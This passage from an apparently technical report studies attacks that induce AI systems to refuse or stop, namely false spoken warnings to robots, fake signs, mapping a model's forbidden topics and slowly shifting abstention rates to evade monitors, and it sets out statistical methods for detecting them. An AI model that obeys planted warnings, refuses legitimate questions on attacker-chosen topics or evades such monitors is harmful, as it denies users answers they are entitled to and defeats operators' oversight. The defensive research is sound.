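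The paper tests four models with seven system prompts and counts all seven as defences, although one is an ordinary prompt that trusts the audio. The table gives percentages for the five most effective phrases. A disruption is a complete stop, a false alert to a person or a reply that only acknowledges the warning.

| Prompt | Full stops, average | Disruption: Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5-Nano | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL |
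|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.6 | 77.0 | 70.4 | 45.0 | 96.0 |
| Obey only registered voices | 57.8 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 59.0 | 100.0 |
| Check warnings against the camera | 30.6 | 31.0 | 10.8 | 71.0 | 86.0 |
| Slow down instead of stopping | 24.2 | 53.0 | 25.0 | 34.0 | 100.0 |
| Reason through four checks | 22.0 | 21.0 | 14.2 | 34.0 | 100.0 |
| Ignore all audio | 11.7 | 5.0 | 26.7 | 34.0 | 98.0 |
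| Wait for three signals | 9.1 | 39.0 | 5.4 | 32.0 | 87.0 |

Steinberg and Gal conclude that defences change the form of the disruption but do not remove it. This fits the results for Qwen, which often acknowledged the warning instead of stopping, but not those for Gemini or GPT-5-Nano, where the best prompts cut disruption from more than 70 percent to about 5 percent. The Qwen figures are hard to interpret because the model often gave such acknowledgements without an attack. With the prompt to ignore audio, the attack raised its disruption rate by only 31.5 percentage points. The measure also counts a one-step acknowledgement the same as a full stop, although the robot may resume its task at the next step.

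More seriously, these defences also make the robot ignore real danger. When told to ignore audio, every model responded to fewer than 7 percent of genuine hazards, and GPT-5-Nano responded to 0.6 percent. A false warning can use the same words as a true one, so no rule based on the words alone can separate them. The camera helps check a warning about a spill on the floor but not one about an overheating motor, and warnings about the motor caused more stops. A robot that waits for three signals can still be fooled, because an attacker can supply all three.

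Two different warnings stopped the models more often than the same warning given twice. Qwen stopped 90.0 percent of the time with two different phrases and 45.8 percent with one phrase repeated. For Gemini the difference was small, 77.5 against 75.0 percent. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency. But one attacker could produce all the warnings here, so treating them as independent makes less sense than it would if they came from separate sensors.

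Removing Qwen's safety training hardly changed how often it stopped (14.5 percent compared with 13.8 percent across all phrases and prompts). This model's weakness therefore seems to come from its general tendency to follow instructions, not from its training to refuse harmful requests. Steinberg and Gal recommend verifying the speaker before the transcript reaches the model, or using safety devices that do not depend on the model, but they did not test either.

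### Signs with a false message

Written signs pose the same problem. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven vision-language models on pictures containing either misleading orders or helpful notices, such as a warning that a microwave is out of use. Without a defence, most models ignored most of the helpful notices. GPT-5 followed 3.7 percent of them and none of the misleading orders.

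The researchers then divided the work among three agents. One read the sign, another judged whether it should override the user's request, and the third planned the action. Six of the seven models now followed 90 to 100 percent of helpful notices, and misleading orders succeeded at most 3.3 percent of the time. DeepSeek followed only 38 percent of the helpful notices.

This avoids the trade-off that Steinberg and Gal found, but against an easier kind of attack. Most of the misleading signs were instructions to take a different or harmful action, which a judge can compare with the user's request. An attacker who wants the system to abstain would instead post a fake version of a helpful notice. Some of the helpful notices in the image-editing tests forbade any change to the picture. A system that follows nearly all such notices would probably also obey one from someone with no right to forbid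 the edit. To tell real notices from fake ones, the system would need to know who posted them, which the picture alone may not show.

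## What probing for refusals looks like in traffic

Someone who wants to make an AI system refuse questions on a topic may first have to experiment on the live system, and those experiments appear in its logs. An operator who recognized them could act before the system started refusing other users' questions.

How much an attacker has to learn about the system depends on the attack. The attacker may first check that the system normally answers a question, since otherwise there is no point in blocking it. Knowing which subjects the system refuses can also help, because a harmless question is easier to block if it seems connected to one of them. An automated search needs the most contact with the system because it has to check after every change whether the system still answers. Other attackers can rely on common knowledge. For example, the malware authors who wrote about nuclear weapons could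 guess without testing that chatbots refuse such requests.

### Mapping what a model refuses

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) measured how many prompts it takes to list the subjects a model refuses. Their program asks the model about a sensitive topic and supplies the first words of the reply, as though the model had already begun to list forbidden subjects. The model tends to continue the list. For each new subject, the program has the model write six requests, then sends them back to it. If the model refuses at least half of them, the program counts the subject as refused and can base another question on it.

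The researchers tested the program on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose published safety training data cover 36 topics. Their abstract reports that the program found 31 of the 36 within 1,000 prompts, although the detailed results add up to 30. Asking the model directly what it would not discuss found 28 and took fewer prompts. The program was more useful on a version of DeepSeek-R1, where direct questions missed the subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

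Such a map takes few prompts to make. A thousand prompts would be a tenth of a week's traffic for an assistant that receives 10,000 requests a week, and would hardly be noticeable in the traffic of a large public service. But the map shows only what the model already declines, not how to make it decline something else.

Rager and colleagues designed the program for auditors, who have good reasons to probe refusals. It revealed a fault in a model that Perplexity, an AI search company, had built from DeepSeek-R1 and described as free of Chinese censorship. A compressed copy of the model refused questions on ten groups of political topics that the full-precision version answered. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that customers had been getting the compressed copy, and the company had fixed the problem by April 2025.

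Other auditors repeat their tests to see how refusals change. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that probes models using more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. In an operator's logs, a project like this could look just like an attacker's preparation.

### Four possible traces

The evidence for the traces below comes from other kinds of attack, existing monitoring tools or the way the searches work, not from logs of a real attempt to induce refusals.

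| Trace | Basis | Harmless causes |
|---|---|---|
| Many requests on one unusual topic | Documented in tests on model copying; inferred for refusal probing | Benchmarks, coursework |
| Near-identical requests, some answered and some refused | Documented for attacks on classifiers; inferred for chatbots | Users who reword a refused question |
| A high share of refusals for one account | Documented in operators' tools; inferred as a sign of this attack | Security work, audits |
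| One question repeated after each change to a document | Inferred from how jamming works | An editor checking a correction |

The last trace should be the most distinctive. The jamming search by Shafran and colleagues would repeat one question thousands of times, interleaved with edits to one document. An operator could find this pattern by comparing the query log with the collection's edit history. Someone correcting a help page might also repeat a question after each edit, but not thousands of times. The DEJA attack, which produces vague answers, is harder to distinguish from such ordinary editing because it needs only a few dozen queries.

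Near-identical requests with different outcomes are weaker evidence of probing, because people often reword a question after a refusal. The order of the outcomes may help tell the two apart, since a user who wants an answer will usually stop after getting one, while someone searching for a refusal has a reason to continue. This is an inference from the two goals, and an operator would have to test it on real logs.

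A high share of refusals is also an ambiguous sign of probing, because any threshold low enough to flag a cautious prober would flag people like the student network defenders Campbell and colleagues studied.

### What operators already record

Cloud providers count blocked requests by account, mainly to find people who want harmful answers. Microsoft offers Azure customers a dashboard showing the block rate over time for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence. If the customer sends an identifier for each user, the dashboard can also list potentially abusive users, each with a score from 0 to 1 and the share of their requests that were abusive.

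These records would help an operator notice an account that collects refusals, but the four categories are too broad to identify a topic such as vaccines. The dashboard also treats blocked content as a sign of harmful requests, so someone who unknowingly uploads one of the altered photographs described by Shi and colleagues could get a bad score.

Microsoft separately monitors Azure customers, considering how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems intentional, as with repeated jailbreak attempts. An AI model or a person then reviews suspicious cases. Someone probing for refusals might score low on severity if they send only harmless questions to find ones the filter blocks by mistake.

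Monitoring can also stop users from getting answers. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily withdraw access to its most cyber-capable models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If a customer does not identify its users separately, the whole organization may lose access, so one user's probing could block everyone else. OpenAI acknowledges that the checks may flag legitimate defensive work.

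OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a similar process for GPT-5 and later models. An organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests first gets an error and a warning email. If it keeps sending them for long enough, usually more than seven days, it loses access. Separate identifiers for each user let OpenAI block one person instead of the whole organization, but OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. For its coding models, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* announced a plan to move from checks on accounts to checks on single requests in most cases. This should protect other users better, but checking each request separately cannot detect a pattern spread over hundreds of them.

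### Early detectors of repeated queries

Researchers first looked for repeated queries in attacks on image classifiers. An attacker without access to a classifier's weights typically tries to fool it by submitting many slightly different copies of one picture. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed watching each account's sequence of queries and cancelling the account as soon as an attack became apparent.

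*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the design that later detectors share. The system keeps a store *Q* of past queries and uses a feature extractor *H* to summarize each one. A new query *x* raises an alarm if, for any stored query *q*,

similarity(H(x), H(q)) > τ,

where τ is a threshold that the operator sets. The detector then rejects the query or bans the account.

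*Blacklight* (2020) criticized the 2019 detector as too resource-intensive for large datasets and found that it caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack in Blacklight's tests. Blacklight cut the success of some leading attacks to as low as zero, but *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that newer attacks can get past it.

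The same paper reviews *boundary detection*, which flags accounts that send many queries close to the line between two labels. This is the nearest equivalent to looking for requests that fall on either side of a refusal. If the guard model outputs a probability, the operator could easily apply this method by counting the requests that score close to the blocking threshold. The warning may come late, because an attacker whose queries are already close to the line has probably almost succeeded.

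Similar queries can also be innocent. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that comparing single queries produces false alarms when ordinary users' queries resemble each other, as successive frames from a security camera always do. The same problem occurs with text, because companies send thousands of requests built from one template. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes checking LLM applications for prompts that are at least 99 percent similar, but to detect attacks that exhaust computing resources rather than probing for refusals. If an operator rejected the requests that triggered such an alarm, each false alarm would cause another false refusal.

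### Looking for groups of accounts

More recent detectors examine traffic as a whole to catch companies that copy a model by collecting its answers, sometimes through thousands of accounts. Each account may look ordinary, so the evidence is in the accounts' combined queries.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) compares windows of 1,500 queries with past harmless traffic by embedding the queries and measuring how much the two sets differ. The test raised false alarms on 0.3 percent of harmless windows and caught every window that consisted entirely of attack queries. When attack queries made up 5 percent of a window, or 75 queries, it caught 59 percent of the windows. PRADA, an older detector adapted to the same task, caught 19 percent of those windows and had a false-alarm rate of 7.3 percent.

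The harmless windows and the reference traffic in that experiment came from the same datasets, so ordinary demand could not drift between them. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran the method on real chat traffic from successive weeks. A threshold meant to give false alarms in 1 percent of cases gave them in 11.6 percent. An operator should therefore set thresholds using whole past weeks of its own traffic and expect some of those thresholds to fail.

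Khilar's monitor summarizes the subjects each account asked about and compares them with the previous four weeks' traffic. It then looks for a group of accounts that depart from normal traffic in the same direction, and compares the group's score with the highest scores from past weeks. The study added simulated copying campaigns to real traffic. Each campaign used 50 accounts, and each account sent about as many queries as an ordinary user.

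Three versions of the monitor caught campaigns built from a set of maths problems in 86 to 100 percent of 17 weeks not used in its design. They raised false alarms about 2 percent of the time. In earlier weeks, monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none of these campaigns.

The monitor detects coordinated groups that concentrate their requests on a topic under-represented in ordinary traffic, whether their purpose is copying or something else. Khilar had expected it to respond to machine-generated questions, but it caught campaigns of human-written maths questions more often, 94 percent of the time compared with 79 percent for machine-generated ones.

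Customers who test a model can therefore trigger the monitor. When 3 or 10 harmless accounts worked through a standard set of school maths problems, the first version of the monitor raised an alarm in 79 to 80 percent of weeks, about as often as for a copying campaign. A broad test of general knowledge triggered it in 2 to 7 percent of weeks.

Nobody in this study was probing for refusals, but the result should apply to a group of accounts that repeatedly ask about one rare subject. It applies less well to a single prober, because the monitor looks for accounts that act together. Recording whether the system answered might help separate some harmless cases, such as a maths benchmark, which should get few refusals, from a search for refusals, which should get many, although an audit of refusals would still look like an attack.

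Khilar proves a limit that applies here. Suppose a harmless group appears in a share π of weeks, and its requests have the same statistical pattern as the attackers'. If the monitor may raise false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, its chance of detecting the attackers is at most

α / π.

The monitor cannot distinguish attackers from harmless auditors whose queries match theirs, so it flags both equally often. If such auditors appeared in half of all weeks and the operator accepted false alarms in 1 percent of weeks, the monitor would catch matching attackers at most 2 percent of the time. An operator can exceed this limit by using information other than the queries, for example by asking auditors to register their accounts.

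The detection rates also come from small populations. The added accounts made up 14 to 50 percent of the accounts in each weekly sample, and Khilar found no usable detector when their share was 2.5 percent or lower. A company whose internal assistant has a few hundred users is closer to the test conditions than a public chatbot. Even where the monitor works, an alarm is only a starting point for human review. In the earlier weeks, almost all the accounts it flagged were part of the campaign, but it flagged only 12 to 31 percent of the campaign's accounts.

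### Attacks prepared elsewhere

All these methods work only if the attacker uses the live system. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledged in 2019 that a query monitor cannot detect an attack prepared entirely offline. TabooRAG, the attack by Li and colleagues, is one example, because the attacker perfects each document on a substitute system. MutedRAG's documents, the altered photographs and the poisoned adapters also require no queries to the service they eventually affect, so a log with no signs of probing is no evidence that an attack is not coming.

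In these cases the operator can see only the effect on other users. That evidence arrives after some people have already been refused answers, and it does not identify the attacker. But it does not depend on how the attacker prepared, and it shows which topic's documents, templates or training data need checking.

Probing can distort this evidence if the operator only counts refusals. Suppose an assistant normally declines 10 of 200 vaccine questions a week, or 5 percent. An auditor then sends 100 more and gets 80 refusals. The rate for the topic jumps to 30 percent, although the assistant refuses other users no more often than before. If a blocking attack raised refusals to 90 among the original 200 questions, the rate would be 45 percent, so the audit looks like a weaker version of the attack.

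The number of accounts affected distinguishes an auditor from an attack. The auditor's 80 refusals all belong to one account, while the attack's are spread among otherwise unrelated people who asked the same question. When calculating the refusal rate, an operator can count only a few requests per account on each topic, so that one persistent prober cannot change the rate much.

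## Comparing abstention by topic over time

An operator needs a rule for deciding when a topic's abstention rate has changed more than usual. The rule has to work for hundreds of topics at once, most of which nobody is attacking. It also has to distinguish a change in how the system treats questions from a change in what users ask, since either can change the rate.

The operator compares the current abstention profile with one from a past reference period and measures how far apart the two tables are.

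### Topics, outcomes and a reference period

A classifier, a clustering of embeddings or a list of names and subjects can sort the requests into topics. The method should use only the text of the request. If it also uses the reply, a refusal may move the request to a different topic, and a change in how the system responds will look like a change in what users ask. The operator should also use the same version of the method for both periods, because a retrained classifier can move requests between topics even when nothing else has changed.

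Narrow topics show a local attack more clearly, but each topic needs enough requests. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) repeats a common rule that every cell should have an expected count of at least 5. At an abstention rate of 3 percent, a topic needs about 167 requests to have five expected abstentions, so 100,000 requests a week could support at most about 600 equally popular topics. Real topics vary in popularity, so the practical number is lower. For rare topics, the operator can pool several weeks of requests, but the warning will come later.

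The table needs a row for everything else, in addition to those for subjects and for named companies, people and countries. Someone should read a sample of its entries whenever this row grows, because an attacker may choose a subject that did not exist during the reference period. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) develops tests for networks whose sensors come and go, much as topics do here.

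Explaining the arithmetic requires only two outcomes, answered and abstained, which the same judge labels in both periods. An operator worried about vague answers can add a third column for them.

The reference period should cover whole weeks, because weekend traffic differs from weekday traffic, and it should be longer than the period under test. The model and its filters should stay the same throughout the reference period. The previous day alone is a poor reference. *Prism* (2025) examined four traces of production LLM traffic and found almost no correlation between a model's request rates on consecutive days. Those services host many models, some of them rarely used, so traffic to one busy assistant may be steadier.

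### Four measures of difference

Let Q be the reference table and P the current one, with each cell *c* holding its share of all requests. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(c) ln(P(c)/Q(c)).

It measures how much more surprising the current requests are, on average, to someone who expects the reference table than to someone who knows the current one. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q changes the result. In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) recommend putting the new data first, because it is more natural to ask how likely new data are under an old model than the reverse.

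The *population stability index* (PSI) adds the two directions together:

PSI(P, Q) = Σ (P(c) − Q(c)) ln(P(c)/Q(c)) = KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P).

Banks use it to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people on whose records they built a scoring model.

The *Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence* compares each table with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

It never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

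*Total variation* is the easiest to picture:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|.

This is the smallest share of requests that would have to move to other cells to turn one table into the other.

The measures differ most when a cell is empty in one of the two periods.

| Measure | Empty in the reference, filled now | Filled in the reference, empty now |
|---|---|---|
| KL(P ‖ Q) | Infinite | Cell adds nothing |
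| PSI | Infinite | Infinite |
| JS | Cell adds half its share times ln 2 | Same |
| TV | Cell adds half its share | Same |

Empty cells are common in abstention tables because a system always answers some topics. A single later refusal on such a topic makes the KL divergence infinite. According to Ba, companies sometimes set the infinite term to zero or merge cells until none is empty. Setting it to zero would be a bad choice here because it would hide what the operator is looking for, a topic that the system always answered and now declines. Adding half a request to every cell of both tables keeps the result finite without hiding the change.

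Ba recommends JS when some cells are small. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) agrees that JS is more stable but considers it less sensitive, and warns that one small cell can dominate PSI and cause false alarms. In its example, however, a cell that grows from 0.1 to 0.5 percent adds only about 0.006 to PSI, far below the usual alarm threshold.

### Separating changed traffic from changed treatment

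KL divergence has a property that makes it especially useful here. Let p be a topic's share of current requests and a its current abstention rate, and let q and b be the same quantities in the reference period. The topic's declined requests then make up a share p·a of the current table and q·b of the reference table. The logarithm in the KL formula splits in two:

ln(pa/qb) = ln(p/q) + ln(a/b).

The cell for answered requests splits in the same way, with 1 − a and 1 − b in place of a and b. Both cells contain the term ln(p/q), and their weights add up to p. Summing over all topics gives the *chain rule*:

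KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ p ln(p/q) + Σ p · d(a ‖ b),

where

d(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The sum with ln(p/q) is the mix term, which is zero when each topic's share of questions is the same as before. The sum with d(a ‖ b) is the within-topic term, the average divergence of abstention within topics, weighted by current traffic. It is zero when every topic's abstention rate is unchanged.

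Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests a week and declines 3 percent of them. Topic A accounts for 2 percent of the requests and has an abstention rate of 4 percent. Topic B accounts for 1 percent and has an abstention rate of 50 percent, perhaps because many questions about it are dangerous.

An attacker now raises A's abstention rate to 14 percent. The system declines 280 of A's 2,000 requests instead of 80, and the overall rate rises to 3.20 percent. The mix has not changed, and the within-topic term is

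0.02 × (0.14 ln(0.14/0.04) + 0.86 ln(0.86/0.96)) = 0.0016 nats.

In another week there is no attack, but a news story doubles B's share of the traffic, and the other topics shrink in proportion. Every topic keeps its old abstention rate. The overall rate still rises to 3.47 percent, and the mix term is

0.02 ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.99) = 0.0039 nats.

| Measure | Attack on A | More traffic on B |
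|---|---|---|
| Overall abstention rate (was 3%) | 3.20% | 3.47% |
| Mix term | 0 | 0.0039 |
| Within-topic term | 0.0016 | 0 |
| KL, whole table | 0.0016 | 0.0039 |
| PSI, whole table | 0.0027 | 0.0070 |
| JS, whole table | 0.0003 | 0.0009 |
| TV, whole table | 0.002 | 0.010 |

The overall rate changes more than twice as much in the harmless week as in the attack. All four divergences of the whole table are also larger for the harmless week, so switching measures would not help. The operator has to split the divergence into its two terms.

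Neither term can be negative, so changes in different topics cannot cancel out as they can in an overall rate. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes such cancellation in banking, where one characteristic of the applicants may shift towards higher risk and another towards lower, leaving the average risk unchanged.

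Budhathoki and colleagues point out that the chain rule applies to the table of topics and outcomes but not to the overall abstention rate. Suppose topic A's abstention rate rises from 4 to 14 percent while its share of traffic doubles from 2 to 4 percent. The higher abstention rate adds 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate if the operator uses the old traffic share, and 0.4 points with the new one. To resolve this difference, Budhathoki and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages over every order in which the changes could have happened, which gives 0.3 points in this example.

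They also exclude adversarial changes from their analysis, and an attack can affect both the mix term and the within-topic term. Users who are refused may reword the question and send it again, which raises the topic's share of questions and puts part of the attack's effect in the mix term. If they give up instead, the topic's share falls, and the within-topic term shrinks even though the system still refuses questions on that topic at the same rate. A topic may therefore be blocked even when its within-topic term is small.

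Operators who have topic counts and abstention counts from separate systems, and cannot join them, can still make a partial check using a theorem in *Effects of Distributional Biases on Gradient-Based Causal Discovery* (2025). If only the topic mix has changed, the divergence of the overall outcomes cannot exceed the divergence of the mix. In the week with more traffic on B, the outcomes diverge by 0.0004 nats and the mix by 0.0039, so the change in mix alone could explain the change in outcomes. In the attack on A, the outcomes diverge by 0.00007 nats and the mix does not change, so how the system treats at least one topic must have changed. This check would miss an attack that coincided with a large change in the topic mix.

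### How much divergence chance produces

Two weeks will differ slightly even if nothing has changed. Suppose that the reference is large enough to treat as exact and that the *m* current requests are independent of one another. Ba shows that 2m × KL(P ‖ Q) then approximately follows a chi-square distribution whose mean is the number of cells minus one. The expected divergence without any change is therefore about

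(cells − 1)/(2m).

The example has three rows (A, B and everything else) and two outcomes, which makes six cells. With 100,000 requests, chance alone produces a divergence of about 0.000025 nats, and the attack on A produces about 65 times as much. With 1,000 topics and the same number of requests, there are 2,000 cells, and chance produces about 0.010 nats, six times as much as the attack. Half of this noise falls in the mix term and half in the within-topic term. To interpret a raw divergence, the operator needs to know how many cells and requests produced it.

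A signal can be detectable even when the average noise is larger, because the noise varies little. With 1,000 topics, the within-topic noise averages 0.005 nats, with a standard deviation of only about 0.0002. An extra 0.0016 nats would stand out if the operator compared the result with this *null distribution*, the range of values that chance alone produces. But an identical attack on a topic one-tenth the size of A would add only 0.00016 nats, too little to distinguish from the noise.

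Fixed alarm levels don't account for any of this. Ba quotes the usual rule for PSI, under which a value below 0.10 means little change and a value of 0.25 or more calls for action. *Metric Hub* (2026) puts the upper limit at 0.2. If the system declined 90 percent of the requests on topic A, the PSI of the whole table would be 0.092, which both rules would class as very little change. Small samples can cause false alarms, because the expected PSI without any change is about (cells − 1)/m, or 0.18 for 10 cells and 50 records. This helps explain why Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, saw a PSI threshold of 0.2 raise an alarm on all 30 days of a test without drift.

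The reference is itself a sample, so it adds noise of its own. If it contains *n* requests, the expected KL divergence becomes

((cells − 1)/2) × (1/n + 1/m).

Comparing one week with another of equal size doubles the sampling variance, while using a 12-week reference adds only a twelfth. Ba calculates that with five cells and two samples of equal size, a PSI test that ignores the added variance has a false alarm rate of 31.5 percent instead of the intended 5 percent.

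The chi-square formula becomes unreliable when expected counts are small, as they would be for many of the 1,000 topics. The operator can instead simulate the null distribution, as du Pisanie and colleagues describe for a fixed reference. A program draws requests from the reference table, as many as the current week contains, calculates the divergence, and repeats this thousands of times. The threshold is the divergence that only 5 percent of the simulated weeks exceed.

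If the reference is not fixed, the simulation has to reproduce both sample sizes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) warns against comparing two halves of the reference period, because this can set the threshold too low. According to the paper's variance formula, that happens only when the current sample is less than a third the size of the reference, as it would be for a monitor that compares one week with several months.

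### Testing each topic separately

To find a small attack, the operator has to test each topic separately. For a topic with *m* current requests and a well-measured reference rate, 2m × d(a ‖ b) follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 by chance 5 percent of the time. The topic one-tenth the size of A has 200 requests. If its abstentions rise from 8 to 28, a change that was too small to detect in the total for 1,000 topics, the statistic is 32. Chance would produce so large a rise less than once in ten million weeks.

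Testing 1,000 topics at the 5 percent level would produce about 50 false alarms a week. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so a topic triggers an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.00005. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed.) The correction makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it can miss moderate attacks.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

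k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k/K) × 0.05.

It then flags the *k* topics with the smallest p-values. With 1,000 topics, a single topic still needs a p-value of 0.00005 or less, but ten topics can all pass if none has a p-value above 0.0005. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5 percent of the flagged topics are false alarms. The procedure suits attacks that spread to related topics, as fine-tuning attacks tend to, because strong evidence on one topic allows related topics to be flagged on weaker evidence.

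The test is too sensitive for large topics. Du Pisanie and colleagues caution that p-values mislead when samples are very large. If a topic with 50,000 requests goes from 3 to 3.25 percent abstention, the statistic is about 10, well above the threshold of 3.84. But the system has declined only 125 more requests, which a slight change in how the judge labels replies could explain. The operator can require a minimum change as well as a low p-value, such as a rise of at least 3 percentage points.

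### Topics that are too broad

A row that covers too many topics weakens the evidence of an attack. If the 200-request topic is part of a row with 20,000 requests and the same 4 percent abstention rate, the attack raises the row's abstentions from 800 to 820. The test statistic falls from 32 to about 0.5, and nobody would notice the attack. Topic A is large enough to remain detectable in such a row, but its jump from 4 to 14 percent raises the row's rate only from 4 to 5 percent, which a busy operator might dismiss.

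*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in comment moderation. The JS measure of overall change in the text was 0.078, well below its alarm level of 0.30, but the share of comments attacking people's identity rose by 3.25 percentage points and set off a narrower monitor. The result illustrates dilution but does not measure it, because the two monitors measured different things and the researchers chose both alarm levels.

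Broad topics can also cause false alarms. Suppose a row called "medicine" covers both colds and overdoses, and the system abstains more often on overdoses. If more users ask about overdoses, the row's abstention rate rises even though the system treats each question as before. The chain rule assigns this rise to the within-topic term because the traffic shifted within a single row.

Splitting the row would reveal the cause. The operator can also use a *fixed prompt set*, a list of test questions sent repeatedly, to rule out changed traffic as the reason for changed answers. If the system still answers the same medical questions as before, the users' questions have probably changed. But a fixed prompt set can easily miss a blocking document, which may affect only one question that is not on the list. The set works better for detecting attacks on the model or the prompt template, which affect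 many questions at once.

### Bursts of similar requests

The noise formulas assume that requests arrive independently, but in real traffic they do not. *ServeGen* (2025) found that production requests often come in bursts that the Poisson process, a standard model of random arrivals, describes poorly. Requests to one general-purpose model were bursty for two days without a break, while a role-playing model had no bursts on the day studied. This is probably because programs, unlike people, send requests in batches. *FineServe* (2026) also found bursts, and patterns that differed by model type and size.

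A test of abstention rates can mislead when the requests in a batch share a template, because the system may answer or decline all of them together. Bursts in time alone do not invalidate the test. If topic A's 2,000 requests come in 100 batches of 20, and every request in a batch gets the same outcome, the operator has 100 independent observations instead of 2,000. The standard deviation of the weekly abstention rate is then 2 percentage points instead of 0.4, and a rate of at least 8 percent, twice the normal rate, will occur by chance about one week in twenty. Under a test that assumes 2,000 independent requests, that rate would be overwhelming evidence of a change.

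One solution is to tighten the per-account limit that guards against probers and count each batch or account only once per topic. Another is to keep all the requests and simulate the null distribution by drawing whole accounts at random from the reference period, so that similar requests stay together. Either method makes the test less sensitive, but its earlier sensitivity was overstated. The attack on A would still be visible, since a rise of 10 percentage points is five standard deviations even with batches of 20.

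### Checking every week

A weekly test at the 5 percent level has a 93 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93). Controlling false discoveries within each week does not fully solve the problem. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, consider an operator who waits for the first alarm and then reports it. If nothing ever changes, every reported topic is a false discovery, however long the wait.

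One proposed method limits the error in proportion to how long the operator monitors. If the limit is α per week and the operator monitors for an average of B weeks before reporting, the expected share of false discoveries is at most α × B. At α = 0.001 and an average of 50 weeks, that share is at most 5 percent. The same limit guarantees that, when nothing changes, the first false alarm takes at least 1,000 weeks on average.

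Other tests stay valid no matter how often someone looks at the results. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes one that sends the same prompts to two versions of a model and scores the answers. The test works like a series of bets that the versions differ. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each batch, multiplies it by a factor that depends on how well the bets did. If the versions behave alike, the expected wealth never exceeds 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The auditor can stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20. A tolerance setting shrinks the wealth slightly at every step, so that differences too small to matter do not add up to an alarm. An auditor could draw prompts from a fixed set and score each answer by whether the model abstained.

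For live traffic, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method adds up small pieces of evidence that a weekly test would discard. To detect a rise in topic A's abstention rate from 4 to 14 percent, the operator keeps a running score. Each abstention adds ln(0.14/0.04) = 1.25, each answer subtracts 0.11, and the score never falls below zero. The operator raises an alarm when the score exceeds ln γ, where γ is the lowest average number of requests between false alarms that the operator will accept.

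In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Halme and Koivunen (2026) give the shortest average delay that any method can achieve when false alarms are rare. It is about

ln γ / KL,

where KL is the divergence per request between the changed and the normal behaviour. If the operator accepts one false alarm a year on topic A, γ is 104,000, and the delay is about 143 requests, or half a day. For a rise from 4 to only 6 percent, it is about 2,500 requests, or nine days. Because γ enters through its logarithm, caution costs little. An operator with 1,000 topics like A who wanted one false alarm a year across all of them would need a γ 1,000 times larger, but the delay for the bigger rise would grow only to about 228 requests. These figures again assume independent requests, and batches would lengthen the delays.

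### Attacks that move the reference

Many monitors compare each week with the one before, so that the reference follows ordinary changes in traffic. This also lets an attacker avoid detection by raising abstention slowly. If the attacker raises A's abstention rate by half a percentage point a week, the test statistic for a typical weekly step is at most about 1.3, far below the threshold of 3.84, so most weeks pass without an alarm. After 20 weeks the rate has reached 14 percent.

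A fixed reference exposes the attack much sooner. By the fourth week the rate is 6 percent, and the statistic against the original 4 percent is about 18, which exceeds even the Bonferroni threshold of about 16 for 1,000 topics.

Retraining a detector on recent data creates the same weakness. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) studies attackers who feed a series of altered inputs to a continually retrained anomaly detector so that it misses a later attack. An abstention monitor that recalculates its normal rates every week is a simple detector of this kind.

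A fixed reference eventually goes out of date. For example, a reference from before Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters would have set off alarms on both coding and biology. The operator can keep a fixed reference alongside a rolling one and replace the fixed one only after a known change, such as a new model or filter. Before replacing it, the operator should run the same prompts on the old and new versions and find out why any topic's abstention rate has risen. Otherwise the new reference will include abstentions caused by any attack already under way.

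## How well drift monitors work in tests

Researchers have tested drift monitors on toxicity, answer quality, safety behaviour and simulated data. None of these studies tested a monitor that tracks abstention by topic against a deliberate refusal attack, so an operator has to use related results to judge how well one would work.

### Detecting a changed model

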